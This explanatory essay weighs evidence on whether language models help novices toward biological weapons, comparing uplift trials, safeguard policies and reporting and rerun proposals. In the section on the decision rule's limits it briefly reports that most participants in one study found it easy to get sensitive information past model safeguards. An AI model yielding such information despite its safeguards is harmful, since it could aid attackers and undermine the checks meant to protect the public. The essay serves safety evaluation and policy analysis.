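RAND, an American research organization, published one of the first such studies in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked small teams to act as attackers and write plans. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts rated how workable the plans were, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' ratings. The study was small and tested only written plans made with 2023 models, so it was weak evidence about laboratory work or later models.

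In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Anthropic made the model's weights harder to steal and added filters aimed at requests for help with such weapons.

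Part of Anthropic's evidence came from its own uplift trials. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe the uplift in those trials as notable, but criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. A trial that small can much more easily justify saying that uplift can't be ruled out than show that it is real.

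RAND's and Anthropic's findings were compatible, because RAND had failed to detect an effect with older models and Anthropic could not rule one out with a newer model. Someone whose policy was to act only on proof of danger could have seen Anthropic's evidence and done nothing.

### Two trials with different answers

Two larger studies came out in February 2026. Both compared novices who had the internet with novices who also had leading models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

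| | Laboratory trial (Active Site) | Computer-based study (Scale AI and SecureBio) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Eight sets of biology questions and problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest |
| Main result with models | 5.2% completed the core tasks | 4.16 times as accurate as without models |
| Main result without models | 6.6% completed the core tasks | |
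| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a virus. The organizers assigned people to the two groups at random, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The team also registered its main measure of success before the trial began, so it couldn't later pick whichever measure gave the most striking result.

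The computer-based study has a more dramatic result but a weaker design. Ten people answered the questions in six of the eight sets, so many of the answers came from the same few people. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets for which the team had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models. Some participants also found questions from two of the public benchmarks online, so the team stopped collecting data on one of them early.

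Both results can still be right, because the studies measured different abilities. A model can write most of the answer to a biology question, but in a laboratory a person has to do the work by hand and notice when something looks wrong. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Making a weapon also requires physical work, so the laboratory trial is closer to what policymakers want to know.

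Neither study shows the most that a skilled user could get from these models. In the computer-based study, models working alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the people with models never uploaded an image to them. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could be major obstacles for a real attacker. So the trial could have underestimated the models' help with each task while overestimating how close the participants came to completing a real project.

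### How much the laboratory result should change anyone's mind

The laboratory trial didn't show that models are useless to novices. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with models and five without. The researchers had expected success rates of 40.4 percent with models and 18.8 percent without. With so few successes, they estimate that the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

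Those figures show roughly how far the result should move someone's beliefs. Suppose a policymaker thought it 60 percent likely that models double a novice's odds of success, and 40 percent likely that they make no difference. The trial had a 64 percent chance of finding no significant difference if models double the odds, and about a 95 percent chance if they make no difference. It found no significant difference, which should lower the policymaker's belief in a doubling from 60 to about 50 percent. If the policymaker had instead thought a tripling 60 percent likely, the same calculation would lower that belief to about 30 percent.

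More detailed measures in the trial favored the models. People who had a model were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5 percent. But they turned to this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a measure chosen in advance.

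Even the clearest result for a single task depends on whom the analysis includes. On the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session. But attendance might have depended on how well the work was going, so it is safer to compare everyone.

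The most reasonable reading is that the models of mid-2025 helped novices a lot with written problems and probably a little in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and conclude that biosecurity policy has to keep adapting to new evidence.

### Evidence, delay and resilience

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that scientific understanding should guide AI policy and that policy should produce more evidence. Governments could encourage developers to test models before release, require them to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. On this view, the lack of good uplift trials in 2024 was partly a policy failure, because nobody had to run them.

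*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also values evidence, but warns that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. It points out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The companies that know most about a model may also have the most to lose from publishing it. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first AI regulations to produce information, for example by requiring developers to register models, assess risks and report incidents.

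The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both groups of authors would require developers to disclose more, and neither wants governments to ignore evidence. When the evidence is incomplete, Bommasani and colleagues worry more about policy based on hype, while Casper and colleagues worry more about policy that is never made. The history of tobacco supports the second worry, but it doesn't show that any particular claim about AI is true, because an industry can also exploit real uncertainty.

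Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on societal resilience, or society's ability to withstand harm, which they call the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations. In biology, resilience could include detecting outbreaks early and producing vaccines quickly. Both would help whether an outbreak came from an attacker with a model, an attacker without one or an animal market, so governments can justify them without settling how much models help novices.

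A government that invests in resilience still needs capability findings to decide how much to spend and which threats to prepare for first, and some defenses take years to build. Some researchers support both resilience and evidence, since Bommasani and Narayanan co-wrote both papers.

### When a dispute should change the decision

A simple rule shows when it is worth waiting for researchers to agree. Let p be the probability that a capability claim is true, H the harm to expect if it is true and nobody acts, and C the cost of acting. If acting would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

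p × H > C

The threshold for p is therefore C/H.

| Harm compared with the cost of acting | Threshold | If p is 60% | If p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times as large | 2% | Act | Act |
| 3 times as large | 33% | Act | Don't act |

Suppose critics find a serious fault in a study, and the probability that its capability claim is true falls from 60 to 20 percent. That is a big change for researchers. But if the harm a policy would prevent is 50 times the policy's cost, the policymaker should act at either probability. If the harm is only three times the cost, the policymaker should act at 60 percent but not at 20.

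The threshold also depends on the policy measure. A filter that blocks a few dangerous requests costs much less than a ban on releasing a model. If the harm is 50 times the cost of the filter but only three times the cost of the ban, a p of 20 percent justifies the filter and not the ban. So people who disagree about whether the evidence is "good enough for regulation" may be thinking of different regulations.

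Anthropic's 2025 policy worked like a rule with a low threshold, because it required safeguards unless the company could show that a model fell short. Such a policy is hard to reverse with a single negative study. To lower the probability that the claim is true from 60 percent to 2 percent, researchers would need a result about 73 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Two independent trials could provide that if neither found an effect and each had a 90 percent chance of detecting a real one. The laboratory trial's result was only about one and a half times as likely if models make no difference as if they double the odds.

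Better defenses can make the dispute over what models can do matter to a decision it did not affect before. If they reduced the harm from 50 times the cost of a restriction to three times, the threshold for the restriction would rise from 2 to 33 percent. With even better defenses, the harm might fall below the cost, and the restriction would not be worthwhile even if the claim were certain.

### What the rule leaves out

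The rule assumes that acting prevents all of the harm. If a safeguard prevents only a fraction e of it, the threshold becomes C/(eH). When the harm is 50 times the cost but the safeguard stops only one case in 20, the threshold rises from 2 percent to 40 percent, and a fall from 60 to 20 percent now changes the decision. This matters in practice because 89.6 percent of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from models despite their safeguards. Evidence about how well some safeguards work may be more useful than another argument about what the model can do.

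The rule also treats the decision as a one-time choice, but a government can often wait or change course. A company can remove a filter that turns out to be unnecessary, but it can't recall a model's weights once the public has copied them. That is a reason to take more care with irreversible steps, such as releasing weights. Waiting is also risky if the harm could happen before the next study is finished.

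Very large estimates of harm are also a problem, because they make almost any capability claim enough to justify acting. If the harm is estimated at a million times the cost, the threshold falls to one in a million. That estimate may be as disputed as the capability finding and have less evidence behind it. A policymaker who uses the rule should therefore check whether the decision would stay the same with a much lower estimate of harm.

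The rule also leaves out how burdens and harms are distributed. A filter mostly burdens the developer and its users, including researchers whose legitimate questions it blocks, while the victims of an attack might have had no say in the release. Adding up the burdens and harms doesn't settle whether this distribution is fair.

### Naming the model, the date and the settings

Policymakers need to know what researchers tested to judge whether the evidence applies to current models. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its three core items are the exact version of the model, the kind of capability claim the paper makes, and whether the model's reasoning mode was on. They estimate that most papers could cover these in about 500 characters, or two sentences.

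Researchers rarely report all the settings that matter. Gringras and Salahshoor could check 3,052 papers in full, and only 36 (1.2 percent) disclosed every setting that applied to the main model. None of the 84 law papers or 705 education papers did. About 72 percent of the papers for which the question was relevant described how the researchers prompted the model, but fewer than 6 percent stated whether it could use tools.

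Small shortfalls in a test can add up. If a test falls short in nine independent ways and each lowers the model's performance by 5 percent, the model will show only 63 percent of what it can do. If each lowers it by 10 percent, the model will show 39 percent. Gringras and Salahshoor use this arithmetic as an illustration and acknowledge that settings interact in practice, so one can sometimes make up for another. Still, the arithmetic shows why policymakers need to know the whole test setup, even when no single choice looks important.

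The checklist takes so little work that a government could reasonably require its core items for any study it relies on. Those items should also include the test date, because a product's name may stay the same while the model behind it changes. But the checklist is still a draft, and disclosure alone doesn't make a test sound. Apple's researchers named their models, stated whether thinking was on and reported the output limit, and they still included puzzles with no solution. Their openness didn't prevent the mistake, but it helped critics find it, which is a good argument for disclosure.

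### Expiry dates and reruns

Iacono proposes that researchers state when their claims will need review. The trigger could be a date, a major new model from the same developer, the retirement of the tested model or a change in its tools. Researchers would then rerun a small set of cases chosen in advance, such as difficult or safety-critical ones, and publish the new results alongside the original ones instead of replacing them. In Iacono's audit of 40 papers and reports, only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model.

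Iacono doesn't claim to know how quickly evidence goes out of date, and nobody has yet shown that a small rerun predicts the result of a full one. Evidence also shouldn't all expire on the same schedule. A finding that a model can't do something dangerous should expire sooner than a finding that it can, because newer models usually keep the abilities of older ones and add others. Evidence about safeguards needs its own expiry date, since a developer can change a filter without changing the model.

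When evidence expires, someone should review the rule based on it, but the rule should not lapse automatically. If it did, a company could end a restriction by delaying the next study. A government could prevent this by deciding in advance which rule applies until the new study is done and who must pay for it.

A study is worth rerunning before a rule takes effect if the test takes little time and money. A team can repeat a set of biology questions on a new model within days, for example. It should first correct any known faults in the test and announce which result would change the rule, so that neither side can move the standard afterwards. An independent group should have access to the models and enough computing credit to run the test. Otherwise, only the developer will be able to produce the evidence.

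Laboratory trials are much harder to repeat. The Active Site trial took eight weeks and offered each participant 39 four-hour sessions. While it was running, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. If novices without models again succeeded about 6.6 percent of the time, a trial would need roughly 870 people, nearly six times as many as took part in this one, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A regulator that insisted on such a trial for every new model would never have current evidence.

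Regulators could instead run cheap tests on every major model and use occasional laboratory trials to check what the test results mean. If a new model scores much higher on the cheap tests than the models in the last trial did, regulators should stop relying on that trial's reassuring result. Easier laboratory tasks, or measures of partial progress chosen in advance, would also provide more information from the same number of people. Some uncertainty would remain, but where the threshold for action is 2 percent, a regulator can keep an inexpensive safeguard in place while the next trial runs.

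### Did Apple's puzzle paper influence policy?

"The Illusion of Thinking" doesn't appear to be the basis of any law or regulation. The EU adopted the AI Act a year before Apple's researchers posted it, and the code of practice and SB 53 are about dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, not the ability to solve puzzles. Advisory reports and briefings for legislators cite much more research than laws do, so some may well cite the paper. But a citation wouldn't show that the paper had affected a decision, and an official who had only seen the headlines might be influenced without citing anything.

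The paper would in any case be poor evidence about the risks these rules cover. A model that makes a mistake somewhere in 255 moves could still give a person good advice one step at a time, and the person could ask again whenever something went wrong. Policymakers who want to know whether a model helps people do something dangerous need to test what people can do with its help.
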